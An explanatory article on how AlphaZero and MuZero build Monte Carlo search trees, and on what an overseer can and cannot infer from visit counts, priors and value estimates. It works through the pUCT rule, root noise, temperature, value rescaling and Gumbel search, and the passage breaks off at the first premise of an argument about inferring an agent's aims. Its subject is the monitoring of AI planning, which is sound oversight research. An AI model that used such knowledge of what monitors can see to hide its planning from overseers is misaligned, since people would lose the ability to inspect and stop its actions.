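# What search trees and value estimates reveal about AlphaZero and MuZero agents

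## How AlphaZero and MuZero search before they act

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). Before each move, they build a tree of possible continuations, estimate how each would turn out, and normally play the move that the search has tried most often. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules. In 100-game matches against champion programs of the time, it lost no games to Stockfish at chess and eight to Elmo at shogi. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at the three board games without being given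 the rules. The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari video games from the images on the screen.

The tree is a data structure in memory, so a programmer can save it and later read which lines of play the search tried, how often it tried them, and what result it predicted for each. Most of the computation inside a neural network leaves no such record. An overseer, meaning a person or system that inspects an agent's planning in order to judge or stop its actions, therefore has more evidence about how these agents plan than about most learned systems. How much more depends on how the tree is built and on whether its nodes hold real game positions, as in AlphaZero, or vectors of numbers produced by a network, as in MuZero.

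### Agents, rewards, policies and values

Both programs learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. In the standard setup, as described in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026), an agent observes the state of its environment and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. In chess, the agent is the player, the state is the position on the board, and the only reward comes at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss. In most Atari games, the player earns points during play.

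A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A value is a prediction of the total reward still to come from a state if the agent keeps following a given policy. When rewards are spread over a long game, later ones usually count for less. MuZero's discount in Atari is 0.997 per step, so a point earned a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.74 of a point.

Newcomers easily confuse reward with value, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts this mistake first in its list of practical pitfalls. Capturing a queen in chess earns no reward, but it may raise the value a lot because a player with an extra queen usually wins.

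AlphaZero uses one neural network that takes a board position and returns two outputs. The first is a probability for every move, called the policy prior because it precedes any search. The second is a single number *v*, the value estimate, which in these games is the expected result on a scale from −1 to +1. AlphaZero could play from the prior alone, but it searches to improve on that first guess.

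### One simulation, step by step

AlphaZero and MuZero plan using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The tree starts as a single root node that represents the agent's current situation. The program then runs a fixed number of simulations. Each simulation has three phases and adds at most one node to the tree.

*Selection.* The program starts at the root and follows actions down the tree until it reaches a state the tree does not yet include. At each node it takes the action with the highest score, which is the action's average result so far plus a bonus that is large for actions with a high prior and few visits.

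*Expansion.* The program adds a node for the new place and runs the network on it once. The network's move probabilities become the priors on the new node's outgoing edges, and its value estimate serves as a verdict on the line of play that led there. Older MCTS programs obtained this verdict from a rollout, playing the game on to its end. As *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on extending AlphaZero to games with hidden information, points out, AlphaZero puts the network's prediction in the rollout's place. (Many people still call a whole simulation a rollout, and Oh uses the word for any imagined sequence of steps.)

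In the *backup* step, the program carries the new estimate back up the path to the root. For every action on the path, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average result to include the estimate and any rewards collected along the way.

Suppose a chess position offers three plausible moves, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The early simulations mostly follow the first move. If it leads to bad positions, its average value drops until the second move has the higher score, and the search switches. Most simulations then pass through the second move, and because each has to end in a new node, they reach deeper into the sequence of replies. The 0.1 move may get a few visits, or none if the other moves' averages stay high. The resulting tree is deep along a few lines and shallow elsewhere. This selectivity is how AlphaZero could manage with searching 80,000 chess positions a second while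 Stockfish searched 70 million.

When the simulations end, the search returns a probability distribution over the moves at the root, called the search policy. Each move's probability is normally proportional to the number of simulations that went through it. AlphaZero sampled its moves from this distribution during self-play training and played the most visited move in matches. During training, Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the priors at the root so that the search would explore moves it would otherwise miss. Anyone reading trees from training has to account for visits caused by this noise.

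AlphaZero also uses its search policies for training. After each game, it adjusts the network so that *v* comes closer to the game's actual result and the prior comes closer to the search policy. Better priors make the next searches better targeted, and those searches provide better training data. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), on learning how much to plan when time is short, uses the same loop for tasks with a single agent, where an estimate of future reward replaces the result of the game. Because a trained prior summarizes many past searches, an overseer may see a move with a high prior because earlier search policies gave it high probability, for reasons that no longer appear in the present tree.

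### MuZero's three networks

AlphaZero can search only when it has a simulator. In chess, it applies the rules of the game to compute the board after each move it considers. Most practical problems have no such exact simulator, which is the reason Schrittwieser and colleagues gave for developing MuZero. MuZero learns a three-part model to use instead.

The representation network turns the agent's past observations into a latent state, a vector of numbers that serves as the root of the search tree. For Atari, the input is the last 32 screen images and the actions that went with them, and the output is a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 in all.

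The dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. In the original version it is deterministic, so the same state and action always give the same successor.

The prediction network takes a latent state and returns a policy prior and a value estimate, the same two outputs as AlphaZero's network.

Search then runs much as before. The representation network runs once, at the root. Each simulation follows stored latent states down to the edge of the tree, where the dynamics network creates a new latent state and the prediction network evaluates it. Applying the dynamics network repeatedly to predict several steps ahead is called unrolling.

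Training also works by unrolling. The program picks a moment *t* from a stored game, encodes the observations up to that moment, and feeds the dynamics network the next *K* actions that the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues set *K* to 5 throughout. At each of these steps the program compares the networks' predictions with what happened in the stored game, and adjusts all three networks together to reduce the total error, or loss:

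$$\text{loss}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\,L_{\text{reward}}(r_k,u_k)+L_{\text{value}}(v_k,z_k)+L_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}_k,\pi_k)\Big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

θ stands for the networks' adjustable weights, and *k* counts the imagined steps from time *t*. The reward term measures the difference between the predicted reward *r* and the observed reward *u*. The designers left it out for board games, which give no reward until the end. The value term compares the value estimate *v* with a target *z*. In board games, the target is the final result. In Atari games, it is the discounted sum of the rewards over the next ten steps and the search's estimate of what would follow. The policy term compares the predicted policy **p** with π, the policy the search produced when the agent actually reached that point in the game. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights.

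None of these terms compares a latent state with a board or a screen, so training doesn't require the networks to predict the next image or reward them for keeping enough information to redraw the current one. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". They consider this an advantage because the model need not use capacity on details that don't affect planning.

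Unlike MuZero, the Dreamer family of agents includes a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into observations. Oh says this reconstruction ties the imagined states to what the agent can observe, but treats the decoder as a design choice with drawbacks either way. Oh also groups MuZero with the "explicit" world models, which have a transition function that can be queried step by step, and holds that explicitness matters for interpretability. This helps an overseer only partly. Anyone with access to the networks can use MuZero's dynamics network to predict what follows from an action, but the output is a predicted reward and thousands of unlabelled numbers.

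### Where AlphaZero uses the rules and MuZero does not

Schrittwieser and colleagues list three places where AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game and MuZero's relies on what its networks have learned.

The most important difference between the two searches is how they compute state transitions. AlphaZero uses a simulator, so each position in its tree follows legally from the one before. A chess player can set up any of these positions on a real board and check whether the program's estimate of it is sensible. MuZero computes each transition with its dynamics network. An overseer can still read the sequence of actions and, where a simulator exists, replay them in it, but the replayed position may not match what the latent state encodes.

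AlphaZero also uses the rules to exclude illegal moves. Its output for chess covers 4,672 conceivable moves, nearly all of them illegal in any given position, and the program sets the probabilities of the illegal ones to zero at every node. MuZero does this only at the root, where it can query the real environment for the legal moves. Deeper in the tree, it leaves the priors unchanged. Schrittwieser and colleagues justify this by observing that the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. However, an illegal move with a very low prior can still, in principle, appear inside the tree with visits and a value like any other.

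When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, it stops there and takes the score from the rules. MuZero's search treats that node like any other and can continue into moves after the game is over. Training therefore treats a finished game as a state that no action can change, so that the network should keep predicting the same result however far the search continues. The stored statistics do not mark where the game ended.

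These liberties did not hurt MuZero's play. In Go it played slightly better than AlphaZero with a smaller network, and it still matched AlphaZero when both programs had up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times the search time used in training. These results are good evidence that the learned model supports sound choices at the root, but much weaker evidence that any particular node deep in the tree corresponds to a position that could occur.

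### What the tree stores, and how big it is

Each node in MuZero's search tree has one outgoing edge per action, and each edge stores five entries. An overseer would base any inferences about the search on these entries.

| Entry | What it records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, visit count | how many simulations passed through this action | the search |
| *Q*, mean action value | the average of the returns backed up through this action | the search, from predicted rewards and values |
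| *P*, policy prior | the probability of the action before any search | the prediction network |
| *R*, reward | the immediate reward expected from the action | the dynamics network |
| *S*, next state | the latent state to which the action leads | the dynamics network |

A new edge starts with *N* and *Q* at zero and only its prior filled in. AlphaZero doesn't need *R* because its games give no reward before the end. Its next state is an actual game position. The list omits the network's own value estimate *v* for each node. Backup includes *v* in the averages, and a programmer who wants to see it has to save it separately or calculate it from the other entries.

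In the original work, both programs ran 800 simulations per move in board games during training, and MuZero ran 50 per move in Atari, where there are at most 18 actions to choose from. A tree of 50 nodes fits on a sheet of paper, but one episode can produce many of them. Schrittwieser and colleagues let an Atari episode run for up to 108,000 frames and, when testing, searched at every fourth frame, so a single long episode can produce 27,000 trees containing 1.35 million simulations in total. Individual trees are much larger in chess matches, where AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and had one minute per move, which comes to nearly five million positions. No one could read records of that size unaided, so an overseer would need software to pick out the parts worth examining.

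The search finishes before the agent moves, so an overseer who finds an unacceptable outcome at the end of the favoured line could stop the action before it has any effect. For an agent whose mistakes could do more harm than losing a board game, this is better than inferring the plan from the damage afterwards. However, MuZero's 800-simulation searches in Go took about a tenth of a second, so either the overseer must be a program or the agent must wait.

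### Where such agents are in use

AlphaZero's methods are now used beyond board games. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, an agent modelled on AlphaZero that searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and together with a separate geometry system it reached a silver medallist's score. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who runs Google DeepMind, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. He adds that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and he expects search and planning to be critical for artificial general intelligence. These remarks don't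 establish that Gemini builds a search tree that anyone could save and read.

Smaller projects stay closer to the original method. *Fast stabilizer state preparation via AI-optimized graph decimation* (2026) uses a network-guided tree search to prepare a class of quantum states, looking five to ten moves ahead and playing the first action the search chose most often. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses an agent of this type to measure how hard a puzzle is, and *WallZero* (2026), on the board game WallGo, notes the growing use of such agents to test whether games are balanced. In these game examples, people already study the agent's play to learn about the game.

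David Silver, who co-wrote the AlphaZero and MuZero papers, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026 and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, the broader approach behind both agents, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning there, was first author of the 2017 work on value prediction networks, which Schrittwieser and colleagues describe as perhaps the closest precursor of MuZero. Reinforcement learning does not require a search tree, though, so the company's future agents may not have one.

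The search record is changing among MuZero's direct descendants. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), which trains a single planner on many tasks, still searches in latent space and keeps visit counts, priors and mean values. *TransZero* (Malmsten and Böhmer, 2025) uses a network that generates whole subtrees of latent states at once, which made planning up to eleven times faster than MuZero in their experiments. Visit counts build up only one simulation at a time, so TransZero had to replace them with a different way of weighing the branches, and an overseer used to reading MuZero's trees would no longer find the most familiar of the five entries.

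## What visit counts say about an agent's preferences

Visit counts at the root of the search tree indicate which action an AlphaZero or MuZero agent prefers most, because the agent normally plays the most visited action, but they are a poor guide to how it ranks the others. Each count is the number of simulations allocated to an action, and the allocation rule combines the network's initial guess, the results so far and the number of simulations already run.

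### The selection rule

At each node, the search follows the action with the highest score under a rule called pUCT, short for "predictor" plus "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In the form that Schrittwieser and colleagues give for MuZero, the score is:

$$\text{score}_a=Q_a+c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N_a}$$

*Q* is the mean value of action *a* at the node (here on a scale from 0 to 1), *P* is the action's policy prior, and *N* is its visit count. The number *n* is the total of the visits to all the actions at that node so far. The factor *c* sets the weight of the prior against the value. It equals $c_1+\log\big((n+c_2+1)/c_2\big)$, with $c_1=1.25$ and $c_2=19{,}652$. It rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over the first 800 visits, so it is nearly constant in searches of ordinary size.

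Everything after *Q* is the exploration bonus, which shrinks with each visit to the action and grows slightly with each visit to an alternative. The bonus is a rule of thumb, so a visit count is not a calibrated measure of how sure the agent is about an action. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes AlphaZero's plain square root of total visits as a heuristic departure from UCB1, an older rule with a firmer statistical basis that uses the square root of the *logarithm* of total visits.

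### A good action with no visits

Suppose the root has three actions. The network gives A a prior of 0.80, B 0.15 and C 0.05. Every simulation through A returns 0.55 and every simulation through B returns 0.50. C would return 0.70, so it is the best action. Unvisited actions start at *Q* = 0, as they do in MuZero, and *c* stays at 1.25.

The first simulation goes to A, which has the largest prior, and so do the next 17. B gets its first visit on the 19th. After 50 simulations the counts are 44, 6 and 0, and the scores are:

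$$\text{A: } 0.55+1.25\times0.80\times\tfrac{\sqrt{50}}{45}\approx0.71$$
$$\text{B: } 0.50+1.25\times0.15\times\tfrac{\sqrt{50}}{7}\approx0.69$$
$$\text{C: } 0+1.25\times0.05\times\tfrac{\sqrt{50}}{1}\approx0.44$$

C's score can rise only with the square root of the total visit count, and it first passes A's on the 112th simulation. That visit returns 0.70, more than A's value and bonus combined, so the search also visits C on the next 99 simulations.

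| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| 111 | 99 | 12 | 0 |
| 150 | 99 | 12 | 39 |
| 211 | 99 | 12 | 100 |
| 800 | 184 | 26 | 590 |

This agent plays A with MuZero's Atari budget of 50 simulations and C with its board-game budget of 800, although the network is the same.

An overseer who sees the tree after 50 simulations would be wrong to conclude that the agent rejected C. The search has not yet tried C, so the counts are 44, 6 and 0 whether C is worth 0.70 or 0.30. By 800 simulations, C has 590 visits if it is worth 0.70 and about five if it is worth 0.30.

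Zero visits means that the search has not tried an action yet. *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (2026), which uses the same kind of search on geometry problems, proves that if values are bounded and the search keeps returning to a node, it eventually visits every available action there that has a positive prior, and keeps visiting each one. Real searches stop long before they reach that point.

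By contrast, the search examined B and found it worse than A, with an average value of 0.50 over six visits against A's 0.55. In MuZero, even this comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the learned model is less accurate on actions the agent rarely takes. An action with one visit falls between unexamined and examined, because the network evaluated it once but the search didn't look at what might follow.

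An overseer can work out whether the search could have tried an unvisited action. Until an action is visited, its score is *c* × *P* × √(total visits), and the search tries it only when that score exceeds the highest score among the other actions. Against A and B above, an action needs a prior of about 8% to be visited within 50 simulations, or about 1.7% within 800. Go has 362 possible moves, so the average prior is below 0.3% and any one search leaves most moves unexamined.

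These thresholds depend on the starting value of *Q*, which differs between programs. *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a worked example from the open-source Go program Leela Zero, shows unvisited moves starting from the value of the position above them, which is 0.44 in that example. If unvisited actions started at 0.55 in the three-action example, C would get its first visit on the 19th simulation instead of the 112th. A *Q* of 0 next to an *N* of 0 is a placeholder, not a prediction of certain loss.

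### Comparing visits with the prior

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, report that the visit distribution at the root approximates a policy optimized for value but held close to the prior. The result comes from Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. They showed that pUCT pushes the visit shares towards the distribution *y* that maximizes

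$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P,y),\qquad \lambda=\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

Here *N* is the total number of visits, |*A*| is the number of actions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The weight λ falls as the search runs, from 0.17 after 50 simulations in the example to 0.04 after 800, so the prior gradually has less influence.

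The prior strongly influences visit counts at small budgets. With C's true value of 0.70 and 50 simulations, the best distribution under this formula still gives A about 70% of the visits, C 20% and B 10%, so the search would visit A most even if its estimates of all three values were exact.

The formula also suggests that an overseer should check whether an action got more or fewer visits than its prior alone would have given it, instead of relying on the raw counts. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, point out that the optimum is the distribution at which all actions have the same score. If *u* is that score, each action's visit share divided by its prior equals λ/(*u* − *Q*), which is larger for actions with higher values. After 150 simulations in the example, A has 99 visits and C has 39, but C's share is about five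 times its prior, while A's is slightly below its own. The search has estimated a higher value for C than for A, but has not run enough simulations for the counts to reflect it fully.

Grill and colleagues list this lag as one weakness of visit counts. After the search finds a promising line, it may need many more simulations before the counts reflect it. To test how much this matters, they had a scaled-down MuZero search, act and learn with the exact solution of the formula instead of visit counts. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the modified agent scored much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, and the two became comparable from about 24. With few simulations, then, the values in the tree contain useful information that the counts leave out. The counts are also coarse with five simulations, since each move's share of the visits must be a multiple of one fifth.

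Bad actions also keep getting visits. Frankston and Howard give the example of two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one winning 60% of the time and the other 40%, with equal priors. The worse machine's share of the visits shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of simulations, but its count keeps growing, so four times as many simulations give it about twice as many visits. An overseer who sees the count of a harmful-looking action rise as the agent runs more simulations should check its share before concluding that the agent increasingly prefers it.

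The spread of visits is also hard to interpret, because in a short search it can mostly reflect the prior. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on chess networks that play without search, argues that visits spread over several moves where exploration is worthwhile and concentrate where the search was decisive. That describes a long search fairly well, but after 50 simulations in the example, 88% of the visits are on A mainly because A's prior was 80%, and the search has not settled how good C is.

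### Noise, temperature and rescaling

Three further mechanisms affect the counts, or the link between the counts and what the agent does.

During training, the program adds noise to the root priors *P* by drawing a random set of probabilities η from a Dirichlet distribution. The search then uses 0.75*P* + 0.25η in place of *P*. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used the same 0.25 weight. Silver and colleagues set the distribution's parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) explains that values below 1 tend to make the noise favour one action, so the search explores that action in depth.

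The noise can change visit counts a lot. Suppose the draw in the three-action example gives 0.6 to C and 0.2 each to A and B. C's prior rises from 0.05 to about 0.19, and its first visit comes on the 12th simulation. After 50 simulations, C has about 20 visits, whereas the same agent in the same position would give it none without the noise. An overseer can tell that the noise caused this difference only if the program saves the priors from both before and after the noise is added.

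Temperature leaves the counts alone and changes how the agent picks an action from them. The probability of each action is

$$p(a)=\frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. For Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues used *T* = 1 for the first 500,000 training steps, 0.5 for the next 250,000 and 0.25 for the rest. With counts of 44, 6 and 0, the agent plays B 12% of the time at the first setting, 1.8% at the second and 0.03% at the third. So an agent early in training may take an action that its own search found worse, and an overseer who infers a preference from that single choice is reading meaning into a random draw. No temperature lets the agent play C, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

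Rescaling matters when values are not already between 0 and 1. Atari scores can run to any size, and a value of several thousand points would swamp the bonus. MuZero therefore replaces each *Q* in the selection rule with

$$\overline{Q}=\frac{Q-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values found anywhere in the tree so far. One consequence is that the counts carry no information about absolute stakes. Two actions that differ by 10 points can receive the same visits as two that differ by 1,000, if everything else in the tree scales the same way.

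Rescaling also lets distant parts of the tree affect the counts at the root. Suppose two root actions have values of 0.50 and 0.55, and these are the lowest and highest values in the tree. Rescaling turns them into 0 and 1, and the search strongly favours the better action. If the search then finds a line worth 0 and another worth 1 deeper in the tree, the two actions' rescaled values become 0.50 and 0.55, and the prior has far more influence over later visits. An overseer should compare the original *Q* values and record the minimum and maximum with them.

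### When root actions go unvisited

Unvisited actions are a problem for the agent as well as for the overseer. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues showed in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (2022) that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy if its search does not visit every action at the root. The action it picks after searching can then be worth less, on average, than one drawn straight from the prior.

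"Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel" gives an example in which searching makes an agent worse. The agent has two simulations to choose among three actions worth 0, 0 and 1, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it tries the two most probable actions and takes the better one, it always gets 0. It would average 0.2 by skipping the search and sampling from the prior, because it would then pick the third action one time in five. Without noise, AlphaZero's selection rule also visits only the two most probable actions.

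Training can then entrench the mistake. The prior learns to match the search policy, which gives an unvisited action zero probability, so the action's prior falls even if the action is good. If C's prior dropped from 0.05 to 0.025 and A's rose by the same amount, C's first visit would move from the 112th simulation to about the 380th. Root noise is meant to break this loop, but Danihelka and colleagues note that it carries no guarantee either, because it can spoil a prior that was already right. A low prior on a dangerous action may therefore mean only that past searches seldom reached it.

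In practice, the fault shows mainly when agents run few simulations per move. When Danihelka and colleagues trained agents on a 9 × 9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 simulations per move or fewer, but their version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations per move, on full-size Go and on chess, the original methods worked well and the new ones were at least as good. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that MuZero could learn Ms. Pac-Man with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that training on visit counts does not guarantee improvement but has been extremely successful.

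### Gumbel search and a different meaning for the counts

The new versions, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, choose among root actions by a kind of knockout tournament. They are named after the Gumbel distribution, which supplies the random numbers they use.

1. The program draws a random number *g* for each action and adds it to the logarithm of the action's prior (strictly, to the network's raw output, which amounts to the same thing). The actions with the highest sums, usually 16 in Go, enter the tournament. This is equivalent to drawing 16 different actions at random according to the prior.
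2. A procedure called Sequential Halving divides the simulations equally among several rounds. Within a round, every surviving action gets the same number of visits.
3. After each round, the program ranks the survivors by *g*, plus the log prior, plus their estimated value multiplied by a large factor. It drops the lower half.
4. The agent plays the action that wins the last comparison.

With 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, the search has four rounds. The eight actions eliminated first get 3 visits each, the next four get 9 each, the next two get 21 each, and the last two get 49 each. An overseer can tell from these counts how many rounds an action lasted, but not which of the last two was chosen, because their counts are equal. An action with no visits was not in the initial sample, and the overseer can infer nothing else about it from its count.

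The three-action example has a very different result under these rules. Given three simulations, the program visits A, B and C once each. Although the visit counts are equal, the agent almost always plays C, because C's advantage of 0.15 in value outweighs A's larger prior with the constants that Danihelka and colleagues used for board games.

In training, AlphaZero sets the policy target for an unvisited action to zero, whereas Gumbel MuZero fills in the action's missing value with an estimate of the current policy's average return. This neither favours nor penalizes the action, so a low prior in a Gumbel-trained network is somewhat better evidence than one in AlphaZero that the action scored poorly in some search.

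In the standard Gumbel MuZero, only the root works like a tournament. Deeper nodes still use pUCT, so their visit counts have to be interpreted differently from those at the root. During training on board games, the agent also still samples its first 30 moves in proportion to visits, because Danihelka and colleagues found that the extra variety helped. A program's name doesn't always show which search it uses. Leela Chess Zero began as an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* notes that its more recent training can use Gumbel MuZero.

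Frankston and Howard's own algorithm, RMCTS, divides the simulations at every node according to the prior alone, so its visit counts don't reflect the values it finds. This lets it evaluate positions in large batches and often makes it more than 40 times faster when searching from a single position. In their small worked example, the search gives 501 simulations to each of two actions, then uses the values to recommend one of them with a probability of 98.4%.

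### Trees that leave out most actions

AlphaZero and MuZero list every root action, including those with no visits. Listing every action is impossible when the actions are, for example, a robot's joint angles. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions at each node and searches only among those. Most actions never enter the tree, so an overseer won't find them listed with zero visits.

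Sampled MuZero performed almost as well as the full version when it considered only 50 of the 362 moves at each node in Go, and 3 of the 18 actions in Ms. Pac-Man. Good play is therefore no evidence that the search considered the alternatives. Sampling also changes what the stored priors mean. In the simplest setting, the selection rule uses the proportions in which the actions were drawn, which may be almost uniform. Dividing visit shares by these proportions no longer compares the search with the network's original probabilities. The overseer needs those probabilities, and a list of the sampled actions, to know what the agent compared.

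Language models raise the same difficulty, since nobody can list every sentence a model might write next. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of search to Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. Each action was a sentence-length reasoning step, and the search chose among a handful the model proposed. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Game24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24.

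When the search budget increased from medium to large, the average accuracy of AlphaZero-style search fell from 56.7% to 53.6% on GSM8K and from 84.3% to 82.9% on Game24. The accuracy of ReSCALE, the Gumbel version, rose from 57.9% to 58.4% on GSM8K and from 83.4% to 85.3% on Game24.

To find out why, Ugadiarov and colleagues read the search trees. Where AlphaZero-style search had given wrong answers, they found visits concentrated on a few actions while possibly better ones went almost unexplored, and the imbalance grew with the search budget. They describe inspecting only the failures, so lopsided trees could be just as common behind correct answers. Their ablation, in which they removed one component at a time, is stronger evidence. Replacing Sequential Halving with pUCT at the root lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. In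 these searches, a very high visit count often arose because the selection rule reinforced its own early choices, and the extra simulations made the agent's favourite action look better supported than it was.

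## What a value estimate predicts and how it can mislead

A value estimate predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given situation onward if it keeps behaving the same way. The prediction can be badly wrong, even in programs that play far better than any human. An accurate estimate still doesn't show why the agent's prospects are good, or whether the agent is aiming for that situation.

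### Three numbers called the value

People use the word "value" for three different numbers in the search record.

The network's value estimate, *v*, belongs to a single node and stays the same for the rest of the search.

Each action at a node has a mean action value, *Q*. It averages the results of all the simulations so far that took that action from that node, so it changes with every visit.

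The search's value at the root, written ν (the Greek letter nu), averages the results of all the simulations. It is the search's forecast for the agent's current situation.

In the three-action example from the discussion of visit counts, *Q* is 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B after 50 simulations, and ν is 0.54. After 800 simulations, the search has found C, which has a *Q* of 0.70, but ν is only 0.66 because 210 of the simulations went through A and B. The agent is about to play C, so ν underestimates the value of its next action.

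Values can also be on different scales. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, whereas AlphaZero estimates the expected outcome, on a scale from −1 to +1. In a game without draws, an AlphaZero value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning. If draws are possible, a value of 0 can mean a certain draw or equal chances of a win and a loss. Programs also differ in whether a node's value describes the result for the agent or for the player about to move. An overseer who confuses the two conventions will misread the values at every second level of the tree.

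### How the search averages its results

Suppose a simulation takes *l* actions from the root to a new node. For each step *k* along the path, MuZero computes a return *G*, which combines the rewards predicted for the rest of the path with the network's value estimate at its end. It starts at the new node and works backwards:

$$G^l=v,\qquad G^k=r_{k+1}+\gamma\,G^{k+1}$$

Here *r* is a predicted reward and γ is the discount. The program then updates the statistics of the *k*-th action on the path:

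$$Q\leftarrow\frac{N\,Q+G^k}{N+1},\qquad N\leftarrow N+1$$

The root value ν is the average of $G^0$ over all the simulations.

Suppose a three-step path in an Atari game has predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0, and the new node has a value estimate of 50. With MuZero's discount of 0.997, $G^0$ is 0.997 × 10 + 0.997³ × 50, or about 59.5. More than four fifths of that comes from *v*, so even a return that includes rewards can be mostly the network's estimate of the rewards beyond the tree.

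In Schrittwieser and colleagues' published formula, the return credited to an action starts with the reward for the next action. The reward for the action itself is stored separately as *R*. Before comparing the *Q* values of two actions, an overseer should check whether the program has already added *R* to them.

Board games have no rewards before the end and no discount, so every return on the path equals *v* at the new node. *Q* is therefore the average of the network's estimates at the nodes the search reached through that action.

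An average responds slowly to a discovery. Suppose ten visits to a chess move lead to positions worth 0.9 to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search then finds a reply that refutes the move, and the next five visits return 0.1. The mean is now

$$Q=\frac{10\times0.9+5\times0.1}{15}\approx0.63$$

A competent opponent will play the refutation, so the move is really worth 0.1. Ten visits at 0.1 bring the mean down to 0.50, and 70 bring it down to 0.20.

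The search may never make those visits. If another move has a value of 0.50, and we ignore the exploration bonus, the search switches to that move once the refuted move's mean value, *Q*, falls below 0.50. *Q* then stays just below 0.50, so an overseer who looks only at the root sees two moves of about equal value.

The refutation appears one level down, where the edge for the opponent's reply has a value of 0.1 to the agent. If the program saved *Q* after every simulation, an overseer can also recover each return. In the example, the mean was 0.671 after 14 visits and 0.633 after 15, so the last return was 15 × 0.633 − 14 × 0.671, or about 0.1.

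### What training makes the number forecast

AlphaZero's training minimizes $(z-v)^2$, where *z* is the result of a game the program played against itself. The best possible *v* is the average result of such games from positions like the current one, so it predicts the result against an opponent who plays like the program. The training games also include random noise and sampled moves, so *v* reflects slightly more random play than in a match. MuZero trains on data from the last million games, some of which were played by earlier versions of the network.

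In Atari, MuZero's target combines ten steps of real rewards with a later search value:

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{9}u_{t+10}+\gamma^{10}\,\nu_{t+10}$$

Since $\gamma^{10}$ is about 0.97, the later search value enters the target with almost no discount. If the agent scores nothing in those ten steps, the target comes entirely from the program's own forecast. An error in ν can then pass into *v*, and then into later searches, until the agent reaches rewards that contradict it.

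When MuZero trains on Atari, it samples moments more often the further the forecast ν was from the target *z*. An overseer could use the same difference to find where an agent's forecasts were wrong, though only after the event.

For Atari, the network's value output is a set of probabilities for the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300, on a compressed scale where a positive score *x* becomes $\sqrt{x+1}-1+0.001x$. The program averages on that scale and then converts the result back to points, which understates the average value of risky situations. If a state led equally often to targets of 0 and 10,000 points, the true average would be 5,000, but a perfectly trained network would give a value of about 2,780. The probabilities would show two separate peaks, but the search receives only the single number, so an overseer interested in risk needs to save the probabilities as well.

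The value assumes that the agent keeps to its own policy, so it reflects how well the agent does from a position more than how good the position is. If an agent has never learned to win a certain chess endgame, an accurate *v* for that endgame is close to the value of a draw, even if a perfect player would always win.

### From a high value to what the agent wants

An overseer who finds a high value at some node may conclude that the agent wants to get there. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

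1. The network gives situation X a high value.
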